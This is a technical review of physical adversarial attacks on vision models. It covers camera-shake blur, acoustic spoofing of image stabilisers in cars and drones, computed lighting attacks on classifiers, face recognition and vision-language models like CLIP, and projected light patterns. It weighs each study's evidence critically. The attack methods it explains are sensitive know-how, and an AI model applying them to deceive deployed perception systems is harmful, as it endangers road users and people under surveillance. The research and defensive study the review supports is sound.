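| Averaged along the camera's path | 85.3 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 |

These percentages don't match 70 trials, because no whole number of successes out of 70 gives 97.6 percent. 80 out of 82 does, and the other seven figures also fit 82 trials if two of them were truncated rather than rounded. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference in the paper or its supplement. If there were 82 trials, the camera's blur fooled Inception-v3 in 70 of them, Inception-v4 in 8, Inception-ResNet-v2 in 12 and Xception in 9.

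At least in a simulator, then, an attack that produces its blur by moving the camera stays nearly as effective if the attacker knows the classifier, but it almost always fails if the attacker relies on transfer. Even the few successes on the other three networks may overstate transfer. Guo and colleagues mention only Inception-v3 as having to label the sharp view correctly, so the others may have mislabelled some cars without any blur.

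Both rows use equal weights, so weighting can't explain the gap between them. Differences in depth probably explain part of it, since the background smeared less than the computation assumed. The computed images also fooled the other three networks suspiciously often, on 83 to 90 percent of the cars, while a whole-image ABBA blur with freely chosen weights succeeded on only 29 to 34 percent of dataset photographs. One possible reason is that shifting a stored picture leaves an empty strip at its edge, which a real camera would fill with more of the scene. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, and they again ran no control with a random direction.

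AirSim's virtual camera can also take each picture separately and move between positions instantly, so the test doesn't show whether a real camera could move fast enough to cover the path within one exposure.

Guo and colleagues photographed a cup with a mobile phone and used ABBA to find a harmful shift. They then moved the phone in the computed direction during a second, longer exposure. Inception-v3 mislabelled both the image with the computed blur and the second photograph. They ignored the cup's depth and adjusted the distance of the movement by trial, so the computation supplied little more than the direction. A reviewer called this one example "far from enough" to show that the attack is possible in the real world. The supplement adds four more photographs. Together, the five show that such blurs can occur, but the success rate can't be estimated because the supplement gives no count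 of failed attempts.

### Moving the lens with sound

In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) worked out how to blur a picture with sound. Many cameras contain an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement and compensates for it. An optical stabiliser shifts the lens or the sensor, a mechanical one turns the whole camera with motors, and an electronic one corrects the picture in software. All three commonly rely on tiny accelerometers and gyroscopes. If sound makes these register movement while the camera is still, the stabiliser compensates for movement that didn't happen and blurs the picture.

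Each sensor contains a small mass on springs, which real movement displaces. Sound near the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate strongly, as regular pushes do to a swing. That frequency is usually ultrasonic, far too fast to look like a shaking hand, but the sensor's electronics read the mass only at intervals. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, a paper on drone cameras, put typical reading rates at tens to hundreds of times a second. A vibration at frequency $f$, read $f_s$ times a second, produces readings that oscillate at

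$$f_a=|f-nf_s|,\qquad f_a\le \tfrac12 f_s$$

where $n$ is the whole number that brings the result into this range. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings a second and its mass vibrates 1,001 times a second. Between readings the mass completes ten full vibrations and a hundredth of another, so each reading catches it slightly later in its cycle. The readings then trace one slow swing per second. At exactly 1,000 vibrations a second, every reading would be the same, and the stabiliser would receive a constant false movement. Engineers call this effect aliasing.

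Loudness alone doesn't produce the blur. Ji and colleagues played white noise, speech and other tones to a phone at the same volume as the attack signal, and none of them appreciably changed the sensor's readings.

### The blur model of Poltergeist

Ji and colleagues compute the blurred image $B$ from the sharp image $X$ by averaging along the path that each pixel follows:

$$B(p)=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}X\big(p+v_k(p)\big)$$

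Here $v_k(p)$ is the displacement of pixel $p$ at step $k$ of the exposure. All steps have equal weight, as in ABBA's camera tests, but the displacement can differ from pixel to pixel. Three movements combine to produce this displacement. $T$ is the exposure time, $u$ is the distance to the scene, and $F$ is again the focal length in pixels.

| False movement | Pixel displacement over the exposure | Appearance |
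|---|---|---|
| Acceleration $a$ sideways or up and down | $F a T^2/(2u)$, the same everywhere | Parallel streaks |
| Acceleration $a_z$ forwards or backwards | $a_z T^2 r/(2u)$, with $r$ the distance from the image centre | Streaks pointing to or from the centre |
| Roll at angular speed $\omega$ | $\omega T r_c$, with $r_c$ the distance from the rotation centre | Arcs |

The two formulas for acceleration come from the distance $aT^2/2$ that a camera covers from rest, and they give very small blurs at road distances. With $F=1{,}000$, an exposure of 1/30 second and a car ten metres away, a sideways acceleration equal to gravity moves the image by about half a pixel. Rotation is much more effective because its blur doesn't shrink with distance to the object. A roll of 0.5 radians per second turns the picture by about one degree during the same exposure, which moves a point 500 pixels from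 the centre by about eight pixels.

Ji and colleagues leave out tilting the camera up and down or turning it from side to side, because these movements bring in scenery from beyond the edge of the sharp photograph. But at 0.5 radians per second, either movement would shift the whole picture by about 17 pixels. The straight streaks in real photographs therefore probably come mostly from false turning rather than false acceleration.

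The attack targets object detectors. Each box that a detector draws comes with one score for the presence of an object and one for its class, and the detector reports the object only if their product is above a threshold. Ji and colleagues define three goals:

- **Hiding** makes the detector miss an object, so the search minimises the product of the two scores.
- **Creating** makes it report an object that isn't there. The search raises the scores for the chosen class and penalises overlap with boxes around real objects.
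- **Altering** makes it give a real object another class. The search raises the scores for the new class while keeping the new box on top of the old one.

All three searches also penalise strong blur and limit the accelerations and the rotation. The attacker can see the detector's boxes and scores but not its gradients, so Ji and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical estimate of how the result depends on the blur's few parameters and uses it to choose each new trial. The blurred images used in the search are computed from one clear picture, so the attacker doesn't need to take a photograph for each query.

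### Poltergeist in simulation and in a moving car

Ji and colleagues tested the simulated blurs on 200 images from each of two collections of driving scenes, using four academic detectors and the one in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. For the real test, they mounted a phone with optical and electronic stabilisation in a car, placed a loudspeaker about ten centimetres from it and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. They filmed a five-second clip for each attack goal in each of four scenes and ran one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, on all 1,800 frames. The table gives success rates in percent. The simulated figures are the lowest and highest averages across detectors and image collections. The real figures are averages over the four scenes, with the range in brackets.

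| Goal | Simulated, any false class | Simulated, one chosen class | Real phone in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 100 | – | 98.3 (95.2–100) |
| Creating | 69.5–97.9 | 16.6–46.2 | 43.7 (17.1–75.7) |
| Altering | 67.0–99.6 | 16.6–34.1 | 43.1 (15.0–81.4) |

Hiding an object is the easiest goal, so its perfect success rate is weak evidence that the search works well. A detector, unlike a classifier, can report nothing, and a long enough blur will hide almost anything from it. In a preliminary test, Ji and colleagues applied ordinary Photoshop blur filters with randomly adjusted settings. A medium horizontal blur hid a car that the detector had found with a score of 0.997, and other random settings made it detect nonexistent objects and mislabel real ones. The paper doesn't compare the optimised blurs with random ones of equal strength, so the search's contribution to the high success rates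 is unknown.

The search matters more when the attacker wants a particular class, but success depends heavily on the class. Computed blurs created a false car in 57.5 to 90.5 percent of attempts and a false stop sign in 0.5 to 16.5 percent. They caused each detector to label trucks as cars in at least 75 percent of attempts. Smearing apparently produces broad, car-like shapes more readily than the outline of a sign.

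The real results broadly agree with the simulation, which is good evidence that sound can produce harmful blurs in a working camera. They are less precise than results from 1,800 independent frames would be, because the frames came from only twelve clips and frames from the same clip are closely related. The goals also differed between scenes, such as getting a car identified as a bus in one and a traffic light identified as a person in another. If Ji and colleagues chose goals that had already worked in simulation, an attacker with a fixed goal would do worse. But the hiding attack worked on nearly every frame even though they computed each blur from a single clear picture and, at the stated speed, the car would have covered about 30 to 40 metres during a clip.

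Short range is a serious limitation. In a separate measurement, the loudspeaker needed 10 watts to produce a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 metres away. Ji and colleagues note that a speaker could also stand at the roadside or be part of the car, but they didn't attack the built-in cameras of a real autonomous vehicle. They also assumed that the stabiliser compensates perfectly for every false movement, and acknowledged that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". A longer version of the study, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), extends the attack to two lane-detection programs.

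### Measuring which blurs sound can produce

Poltergeist first searches for a harmful blur and then tries to produce it with sound. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) points out that this often fails because the gyroscope's horizontal and vertical axes tend to have the same natural frequency. A sound that affects one axis also affects the other, so the attacker can't set the two movements independently.

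Zhu and colleagues therefore start from blurs that a real camera has already produced. They take a clear picture $v$ and a picture $u$ of the same scene blurred by sound, then look for the kernel $h$ that best turns one into the other:

$$\min_h \left\|\,u-(v^{\gamma}*h)^{1/\gamma}\right\|_2,\qquad \gamma=2.2$$

The symbol $*$ means applying the kernel at every pixel. The two powers correct for the camera's response curve, which ABBA and Poltergeist both ignore. Zhu and colleagues use the kernel to determine the strength and direction of the movement.

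An attacker can also use the blur to activate an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that misleads a classifier or detector from anywhere in the picture. The attacker trains the patch to work only when the chosen blur is present. One part of the training loss rewards errors under that blur, and another rewards correct answers without it or under other blurs, such as those from ordinary driving. Cars the attacker isn't targeting can then pass the patch safely, which makes it harder to discover.

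In *TPatch*, Zhu and colleagues tested the sound attack on eight image classifiers as well as three detectors. The patch causes the error, however, so the results don't show that blur from sound can fool a classifier without a patch. In driving tests, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100 percent for hiding an object and 86.4 percent for creating one, both against detectors.

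### The kernel of a sinusoidal shake

Zhu and colleagues model the movement as a sine wave, so that the picture shifts back and forth along a line by $x(t)=A\sin\omega t$. The kernel is U-shaped because the camera lingers at the two ends of its path. The speed at position $x$ is $\omega\sqrt{A^2-x^2}$, and the camera passes each position twice in a full swing lasting $2\pi/\omega$. The share of the exposure spent between $x$ and $x+dx$ is therefore

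$$p(x)\,dx=\frac{2\,dx}{\omega\sqrt{A^2-x^2}}\cdot\frac{\omega}{2\pi}=\frac{dx}{\pi\sqrt{A^2-x^2}}$$

This is the arcsine distribution. The outermost tenths of the two halves of the path together receive 29 percent of the light, compared with 10 percent in a steady slide. Edges therefore appear double, like two overlapping copies of the object joined by a faint smear. The frequency $\omega$ cancels out, so one complete swing gives the same kernel as hundreds.

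The two papers that use this motion differ on how many swings occur during an exposure. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* assumes that the camera vibrates at the frequency of the sound, about 866 times in 1/30 second. Zhu and colleagues attribute the blur to the slow, aliased signal that the stabiliser follows. Their explanation is more plausible for a stabilised camera, because a motor would have to move the lens back and forth some 26,000 times a second to keep up with the sound. The kernel is the same either way as long as the exposure covers complete swings. With less than a full swing, the blur would depend on where the lens was when the exposure began. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by aiming for one swing per exposure.

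*Out of Sight, Out of Track* averages its ten shifted copies of the picture as follows:

$$B=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathcal{T}_{\delta_k}(X),\qquad \delta_k=(A_x,A_y)\,\sin\frac{2\pi k}{10}$$

$\mathcal{T}_\delta$ shifts the picture by $\delta$, and $A_x$ and $A_y$ are the largest horizontal and vertical displacements. The attack adjusts both, and the starting phase of the swing, by projected gradient descent. It caps the displacement at 3 percent of the image width because a stop limits how far a stabiliser's lens can move. ABBA allowed 40 percent on dataset photographs.

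Ten copies only coarsely approximate a real shake. With the phase at zero, they fall at only five positions, at the centre and at 59 and 95 percent of the distance to each end. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the largest allowed shake leaves gaps of up to 34 pixels between copies, which a real shake would fill in. Changing the phase moves the copies, but after 866 real swings the starting phase would make almost no difference. Some of the optimised blur's strength may therefore come from the approximation.

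The paper tested the blur on five programs that track pedestrians through video. The test used stored video, with no camera involved, and full access to the programs. The main score, HOTA, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a program finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. Blurring three frames at a time lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points.

### Drones and webcams

The strongest recent results with real hardware come from Li and colleagues, who used sound to steer a drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps its camera level. The attack relies on the view drifting between frames, not on blur within a frame. The drift disrupts the tracking program, which relies on objects moving smoothly, so it follows the wrong person or vehicle or loses its target. In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five tracking programs, the attack succeeded in 93.6 percent of trials.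 The program switched to the wrong target in 75.0 percent and lost its target in 18.6 percent. Against a real commercial drone, on the bench and in flight, the attack succeeded in 95.5 percent of trials.

In its main form, the attack requires physical access to the drone to attach a sound source and a motion sensor. The attacker must also study an identical gimbal beforehand and keep track of the drone and both possible targets throughout. The high success rate applies to a well-prepared attacker in an open area with no other nearby objects, and it measures tracking, not image classification.

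Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tested whether sound could affect a camera with no stabiliser. They used audible and near-audible frequencies up to 200 hertz, reasoning that low-pitched sound travels further and bends around obstacles more easily than ultrasound. Their webcam focuses by moving a light, loosely held lens, and they think the sound makes this lens vibrate. They filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, for three seconds at each frequency, and ran the detector YOLOv11 on the video.

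In two frequency bands, 20 to 30 and roughly 155 to 180 hertz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 percent compared with silence, and the detector's average confidence fell by more than 7 percent. The detector missed some objects, misclassified others, and reported a few that weren't there. The detection rate is the share of reported detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, not the share of real objects found. Low-confidence false detections would therefore lower it, and objects the detector missed completely might not count.

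The effect is much weaker than Poltergeist's, partly because Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues swept through frequencies without optimising the blur against the detector. Their experiment shows that vibration can degrade detection even when the camera has no stabiliser, but not that sound can do so from a distance. They fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the vibration reached it through solid contact. They took no measurements with the two apart, which leaves the claimed advantage in range untested.

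## Changing the lighting of an image by computation

To test a change of light on a stored photograph, an attacker needs an illumination model, which is a formula for how the change alters each pixel. The simplest models have two parameters and use no information about the scene, while the most detailed require the shape of every surface. Adding parameters usually makes an attack succeed more often, but the resulting image may show lighting that no lamp could produce.

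### Gain and offset

The simplest model multiplies every pixel value by a gain $a$ and adds an offset $b$:

$$x'=a\,x+b$$

The attacker needs no gradient because the lighting model has only two parameters, the gain $a$ and the offset $b$. A grid of 100 gains and 100 offsets covers the whole range with 10,000 images. Limits on $a$ and $b$ keep the picture from turning white or black. The lighting model is simple enough for formal proofs of robustness.

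A gain closely matches a change of exposure. Under the response curve $g(x)=x^{1/2.2}$, doubling the light multiplies every stored value by 1.37, except where pixels reach full white. An attacker could produce the effect of a gain below 1 by dimming the lamps that light the whole scene.

A lamp does not add the same offset to every pixel value, because a black surface reflects almost none of the light that falls on it. Veiling glare adds the same amount of light everywhere, but the camera's response curve converts it into unequal changes in pixel value. On a scale of 0 to 255, glare equal to 5 percent of full white raises a black pixel from 0 to 65, but raises a brighter pixel from 186 to only 194.

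### The lightness curve of ALA

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, replace the straight line with a freely shaped curve. Their adversarial lightness attack first converts the picture to Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. It changes only the lightness $x$, which runs from 0 to 1. The program divides this range into $T$ equal pieces, and a pixel whose lightness lies in piece $t$ gets the new value

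$$F_\theta(x)=\frac{T}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i}\left[\theta_t\left(x-\frac{t-1}{T}\right)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\theta_i\right]$$

Each $\theta_t$ sets the slope of one piece. With two pieces and $\theta=(1,3)$, for example, the curve rises slowly and then steeply, so a mid-grey of 0.5 darkens to 0.25. Equal values of $\theta$ leave the picture unchanged. Huang and colleagues use 64 pieces, which gives the attacker 64 parameters, or effectively 63, because only their ratios affect the curve.

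The search takes 100 gradient steps that reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any wrong class. The gradient for each $\theta_t$ combines effects on pixels all over the picture, because pixels of the same lightness change together.

In the plain version, every slope $\theta_t$ must be positive, so lighter pixels stay lighter than darker ones. This version fooled the classifier ResNet50 on 84.3 percent of images. Huang and colleagues then allowed negative slopes, which let the curve reverse the order of light and dark, and started the search from random slopes instead of the unchanged photograph. These two changes raised the success rate to 99.0 percent, but the pictures looked unnatural. Some areas became too bright or too dark, and others merged into nearly uniform patches.

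Two naturalness terms are meant to prevent this. The first confines the new lightness to the range between the darkest and lightest values in the original photograph. This does little for a photograph that already contains near-black and near-white. The second discourages flat pieces of the curve, which give many different pixels almost the same lightness. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\theta_t|,\qquad \beta=0.3$$

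where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}$ is the gap between the two scores. (The paper also prints the objective as a maximisation with a minus sign before the second term. That would flatten the curve, so it is presumably a slip.) The second term has a loophole: multiplying every $\theta_t$ by the same factor improves it without changing the curve.

The range limit appears to account for most of the naturalness terms' effect. Adding it alone to the plain version lowered the success rate from 84.3 to 73.7 percent. It also lowered LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the original that uses a neural network's internal features, from 0.072 to 0.041. The second term barely changed either figure. The full attack, with both terms and both relaxations, fooled ResNet50 on 97.5 percent of images. Its LPIPS was 0.124, compared with 0.195 without the naturalness terms.

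### ALA on ImageNet and Places-365

Huang and colleagues tested the full attack on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,095 from Places-365, a scene-recognition dataset. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates when they tried the images on the other networks in the same experiment.

| Network attacked | ALA | PGD noise, budget 2/255 | ALA, transfer |
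|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet50 | 97.5 | 92.9 | 28.6–44.1 |
| ImageNet: DenseNet121 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 33.2–44.6 |
| ImageNet: VGG19 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 20.4–33.8 |
| ImageNet: MobileNet-v2 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 19.4–34.1 |
| Places-365: ResNet50 | 98.9 | 78.4 | 43.0–54.5 |
| Places-365: DenseNet161 | 96.4 | 79.4 | 44.2–45.9 |
| Places-365: MobileNet-v2 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 30.5–31.2 |

ALA beats the noise attack on every network, although it has only 64 parameters and the noise attack can change every pixel separately. But the noise is limited to 2/255, half the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and ALA changes the pictures much more visibly, with an average LPIPS between 0.109 and 0.131, compared with 0.005 for the noise. The search also starts from a random curve, and the experiment has no control that uses random curves alone, so some of the successes, particularly in transfer, may have little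 to do with the optimisation.

Huang and colleagues argue that ALA's pictures look more natural than those of other attacks. Part of their evidence is NIQE, a score that, like BRISQUE, rates a picture without comparing it with the original. On ImageNet, ALA scores about 29 and PGD about 47, where lower is better. These scores are poor evidence of naturalness because the PGD images are almost exact copies of the original photographs, so by this measure ALA's pictures would be far more natural than ordinary photographs.

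A lamp can't reproduce a freely shaped lightness curve. The curve changes a pixel according to its value, while the effect of a lamp depends on where the surface is and which way it faces. If a grey wall in sunlight and a white cup in shadow have the same lightness in the image, the curve changes both equally, whereas a lamp aimed at the cup would brighten only the cup. A smoothly rising curve could come from a camera with a different response, but a curve that reverses light and dark could not come from dimming or brightening the whole scene.

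ALA's colours are also physically unrealistic. When the light on a scene halves, the values in Lab's two colour channels fall to about 79 percent of what they were, except in very dark pixels. ALA leaves these values unchanged, so anything it darkens looks too strongly coloured.

Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack with real lamps. They photographed an object, computed an adversarial picture with a simpler 16-piece curve and no random start, and arranged lights by hand until the scene looked like that picture. They then took a second photograph from the same viewpoint, which ResNet50 misclassified for 80 percent of the 50 objects tested. In their example, the main visible change was darker shadows of a cup and some bookshelves.

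The lamps could only approximate the computed picture, and the paper doesn't report how often an arbitrary rearrangement of lights fooled the classifier or how many arrangements were tried for each object. The result is better evidence that ResNet50 is sensitive to indoor lighting than that ALA can find the right lighting for an attack.

### A smooth field across the picture

Light often falls unevenly on a scene. The simplest way to model this is to give the gain a different value $V(p)$ at each pixel:

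$$I'(p)=V(p)\,I(p)$$

*Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) applies this formula to photographs of the retina and points out that real exposure varies smoothly across an image. Without a smoothness requirement, the attacker could choose a separate value for every pixel, and the result would be pixel noise written as a multiplication.

One way to get a smooth field is to derive it from a lens. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, used vignetting, the darkening towards the corners of many photographs:

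$$V(p)=\frac{1}{\big(1+(r_p/f)^2\big)^2}\;(1-\alpha r_p)\;\mathcal{T}_p(\tau,\chi)$$

Here $r_p$ is the pixel's distance from the centre, $f$ is the focal length and $\alpha$ is the strength of an extra loss of light towards the edge. $\mathcal{T}_p$ describes the camera's tilt using the angles $\tau$ and $\chi$. The attacker adjusts $f$, $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\chi$ within fixed limits, in up to 40 gradient steps.

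This attack fooled four standard networks on 9 to 21 percent of the photographs in the DEV set. When Tian and colleagues let the middle factor take a separate value at every pixel, the success rate rose to between 97 and 99 percent. They penalised departures from the smooth formula near the centre, but not in the darker outer region. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from giving up smoothness. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) describes the same conflict between strength and smoothness for the uneven brightness of medical scans, where the search produces a noise-like field unless it is constrained to produce a smooth one.

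A compromise is to let the attacker set the field at a few control points and fill in the rest with a spline, a smooth interpolating surface. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) does this for magnetic-resonance scans and rescales the field to keep it within a maximum strength. The number of control points determines how finely the attacker can shape the field.

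A lamp could produce a smooth field on a flat, matte surface such as a poster or road sign. Halving the stored values there would require reducing the light to about 22 percent of its original level, because of the response curve. In a scene with depth, the brightness from a lamp changes abruptly where a near object hides a distant one, but the computed field varies smoothly across that boundary.

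### Relighting a face

To model how light falls on a solid object, the program has to know which way each part of its surface faces. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, estimate this from a photograph of a face, together with the light in which someone took it. They assume that skin is matte, so that each pixel is the product of the skin's reflectance, or albedo, and a shading value $s$. They then divide out the old shading and multiply by the new:

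$$I'(p)=\frac{s(n_p,L')}{s(n_p,L)}\,I(p)$$

The vector $n_p$ is the direction in which the skin faces at pixel $p$, $L$ is the original light and $L'$ is the new one. The albedo cancels, which is why the method is called the albedo-quotient attack. If the shading on a cheek falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the pixel value halves, whatever the colour of the skin. The division is unreliable where the original shading is close to zero, because small errors in the estimate have a large effect there.

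The attacker controls nine numbers, called spherical-harmonic coefficients, which describe the light from all directions as a sum of nine smooth patterns. One pattern is uniform, three brighten one side and darken the opposite side, and five add finer variation. The resulting shading is smooth, but it omits cast shadows, so a nose does not darken the cheek behind it.

A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a vector and compares two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack minimises this similarity between the relit and original photographs. It takes ten steps along the sign of the gradient, and no coefficient may change by more than $\epsilon$.

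Zhang and colleagues measure the damage with AUC, the probability that the network gives a pair of photographs of the same person a higher similarity than a pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5. On the CelebA collection, the network FaceNet scored 0.997 on the original photographs. With $\epsilon=0.4$, random relighting lowered the score to 0.993 and optimised relighting lowered it to 0.895. With $\epsilon=0.8$, random relighting lowered it to 0.951 and optimised relighting to 0.725. Optimisation clearly strengthens the attack, but the comparison favours it somewhat, because a random change within the limit is on average only half the limit, while the ten optimised steps can move every coefficient to the limit.

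Lighting optimised against FaceNet also worked against two other networks, ArcFace and CosFace. With $\epsilon=0.8$, it lowered their AUCs from 0.946 and 0.961 to about 0.73, the same level as FaceNet's. Random relighting lowered them only to about 0.88. At the two larger limits, FaceNet was most sensitive to changes in the light from below.

For a physical test, Zhang and colleagues mounted a bulb on a robot arm. They moved it until the estimated light on a volunteer's face matched the computed light as closely as possible in direction and distance, then took a new photograph. Similarity to the reference picture fell from 0.71 to 0.31 in the computed picture but only to 0.59 in the photograph, a drop about 30 percent as large. A single bulb can't reproduce every combination of nine coefficients, and some combinations may require negative light from certain directions. The test shows that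 a computed light can guide the placement of a real one, but with one volunteer and no recognition threshold, it doesn't show how often such a lamp would prevent identification.

### Moving the lights in a rendered scene

In a rendered scene, the attacker knows every shape and surface and can move the lights directly. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) writes the image as $Y=r(X)$, where $r$ is the rendering program and $X$ is the list of scene parameters. The attack searches for changes to $X$, rather than to the pixels, that lower the classifier's probability for the correct class.

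The paper tests two kinds of renderer. The first is differentiable, so gradients pass through it to the light, the surface directions and the material. The second is Blender, an ordinary rendering program that provides no gradients. There, the attacker estimates the effect of each parameter $X_d$ by rendering the scene twice, with that parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial X_d}\approx\frac{\mathcal{L}(X+\delta e_d)-\mathcal{L}(X-\delta e_d)}{2\delta}$$

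where $e_d$ selects the parameter and $\delta$ is a small step. Five numbers describe the light in Blender: the brightness of the surroundings, the brightness of one lamp, and the lamp's position in three dimensions.

To keep the change subtle, the differentiable version lets each colour value change by at most 18 out of 255. On 233 rendered objects, changing only the light fooled an older network, AlexNet, in 29.6 percent of cases and ResNet-34 in 14.2 percent. Changing pixels directly succeeded in at least 99.6 percent of cases, with much smaller changes on average. The limit hardly explains the difference, because it affected fewer than two pixels on average in each lighting attack on ResNet-34. A more likely reason is that changing the light alters many pixels at once and can't exploit fine detail.

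The results in Blender were weaker still. Even when the attacker could also rotate, move and recolour the object, the search fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6. Changing the light worked better against a program that answers questions about simple rendered scenes. With the differentiable renderer, changing the light alone produced wrong answers in 48.7 percent of attempts.

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* also tested whether physical changes could reproduce the effect of pixel noise. For AlexNet, the search for matching scene parameters preserved the wrong label in only 8 cases, and the original label returned in most of the others. Better optimisation might raise that number, but the result supports the view that pixel noise rarely corresponds to a change in the scene.

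Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* that the earlier differentiable renderer was a neural network trained to imitate rendering. They instead derive exact gradients for a simpler model with matte surfaces, distant light and no reflections between surfaces. The attacker controls 49 spherical-harmonic coefficients for each of the three colour channels, 147 in all. Most have little effect on matte surfaces, since the first nine per channel reproduce the shading to within about 1 percent.

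Lights optimised against a ResNet also fooled four other networks, with success rates from 43.5 percent on DenseNet to 81.2 percent on AlexNet. A light optimised for one view fooled the classifier from 29.4 percent of unseen views, and one optimised for five views did so from 64.2 percent. Liu and colleagues still found successful attacks when they restricted the attacker to a three-parameter model of daylight, but with more difficulty.

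An attacker could in principle recreate a Blender lamp in a real room, provided that the room and its surfaces matched the model. Reproducing 147 lighting coefficients would take something closer to a dome of lamps around the object, and even that could not supply negative light. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under projected light, but they were testing training on relit images, not reproducing an attack. Studies with newer renderers haven't settled whether adversarial lighting can be reproduced physically either. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the lighting, but its attack optimises an object's surface pattern.

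### Relighting for vision-language models

Recent attacks use image generators to relight ordinary photographs, and they target vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text together. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light as a sum of three soft spots:

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-c_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

Each of the three spots has a brightness $I_i$, a radius $r_i$ and a centre $c_i$ with two coordinates, so the attacker chooses 12 numbers. IC-Light, an image generator trained to change lighting, then produces the relit photograph. An evolutionary search tries 20 lighting arrangements at a time, for up to 200 rounds, and uses the best to choose the next batch. Penalties discourage large visible changes and keep the spots apart.

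The table shows the percentage accuracy of four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs. CLIP is a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels.

| Model | Original | Random relighting | Optimised relighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |

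Random relighting causes between a third and two thirds of the total loss. Some of this may come from the image generator rather than the light. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o rated the original photographs 3.65 for naturalness and the randomly relit ones no more than 2.56. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) lowered accuracy on the same photographs further, to between 11 and 36 percent, with a computed triangle of coloured light (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*). They later reproduced the triangle with a torch.

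*Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses IC-Light, but guides it with a second picture that shows only a gradient of coloured light. ChatGPT suggests the gradient's colours and direction. A search then adjusts the colours and their balance before changing the gradient picture pixel by pixel. The attack lowered the accuracy of the model BLIP on questions about photographs from 86.5 to 58.3 percent. ALA, which Yang and colleagues adapted to the same task, lowered it only to 79.8 percent, so its near-perfect success against ordinary classifiers did not extend to this task.

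The pixel-by-pixel step accounts for most of this attack's effect. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on BLIP-2's image captions, using CIDEr to score how well they agreed with captions written by people. Adjusting only the lighting parameters lowered the score from 1.33 to 1.14, editing only the light picture pixel by pixel lowered it to 0.87, and doing both lowered it to 0.81. The edited light picture can contain detail that no simple arrangement of lamps would produce, and they did not try to recreate it in front of a camera.

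## Projecting computed light patterns onto an object

With a lamp, an attacker can choose only the position, colour and brightness of the light. A projector can light each small patch of an object differently, which comes much closer to controlling individual pixels in the camera's image. But the object's surface changes the pattern when it reflects the light towards the camera.

### The first searches with a projector

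Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, tested every candidate pattern on the real equipment, so they did not have to predict that change. They printed a picture of a horse from CIFAR-10, fixed it to a wall and projected a black 32-by-32 grid with one coloured cell onto it. The attacker controlled the cell's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. They chose these five values using differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly selects and modifies the best. They photographed the scene under each candidate and gave the photograph to a small classifier. The probability of "horse" fell from 98 to 22 percent. For a toy car, "automobile" fell from 89 to 43 percent and "truck" rose from 11 to 57 percent.

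These two tests don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of projecting any light at all. Nichols and Jasper added controls for this in a second experiment, which used one figurine for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They compared three kinds of projected light: plain white, white with one cell in a random place, and white with a cell chosen by the search. Projected light reduced the correct class's probability for six of the ten figurines. The table gives the average probability in percent.

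| Figurine | Room light only | White light | Random cell | Searched cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Cat | 99.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Deer | 99.9 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 47.3 |
| Dog | 99.3 | 51.2 | 48.2 | 38.6 |
| Frog | 88.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Truck | 100 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 |

Plain white light worked about as well as the pattern found by the search, except perhaps on the dog. The last column somewhat understates how well the search worked, because it averages all 200 candidates, including the poor ones. The best candidate reduced "dog" to 12.3 percent, but one of only 20 photographs with a random cell reduced it to 13.6 percent.

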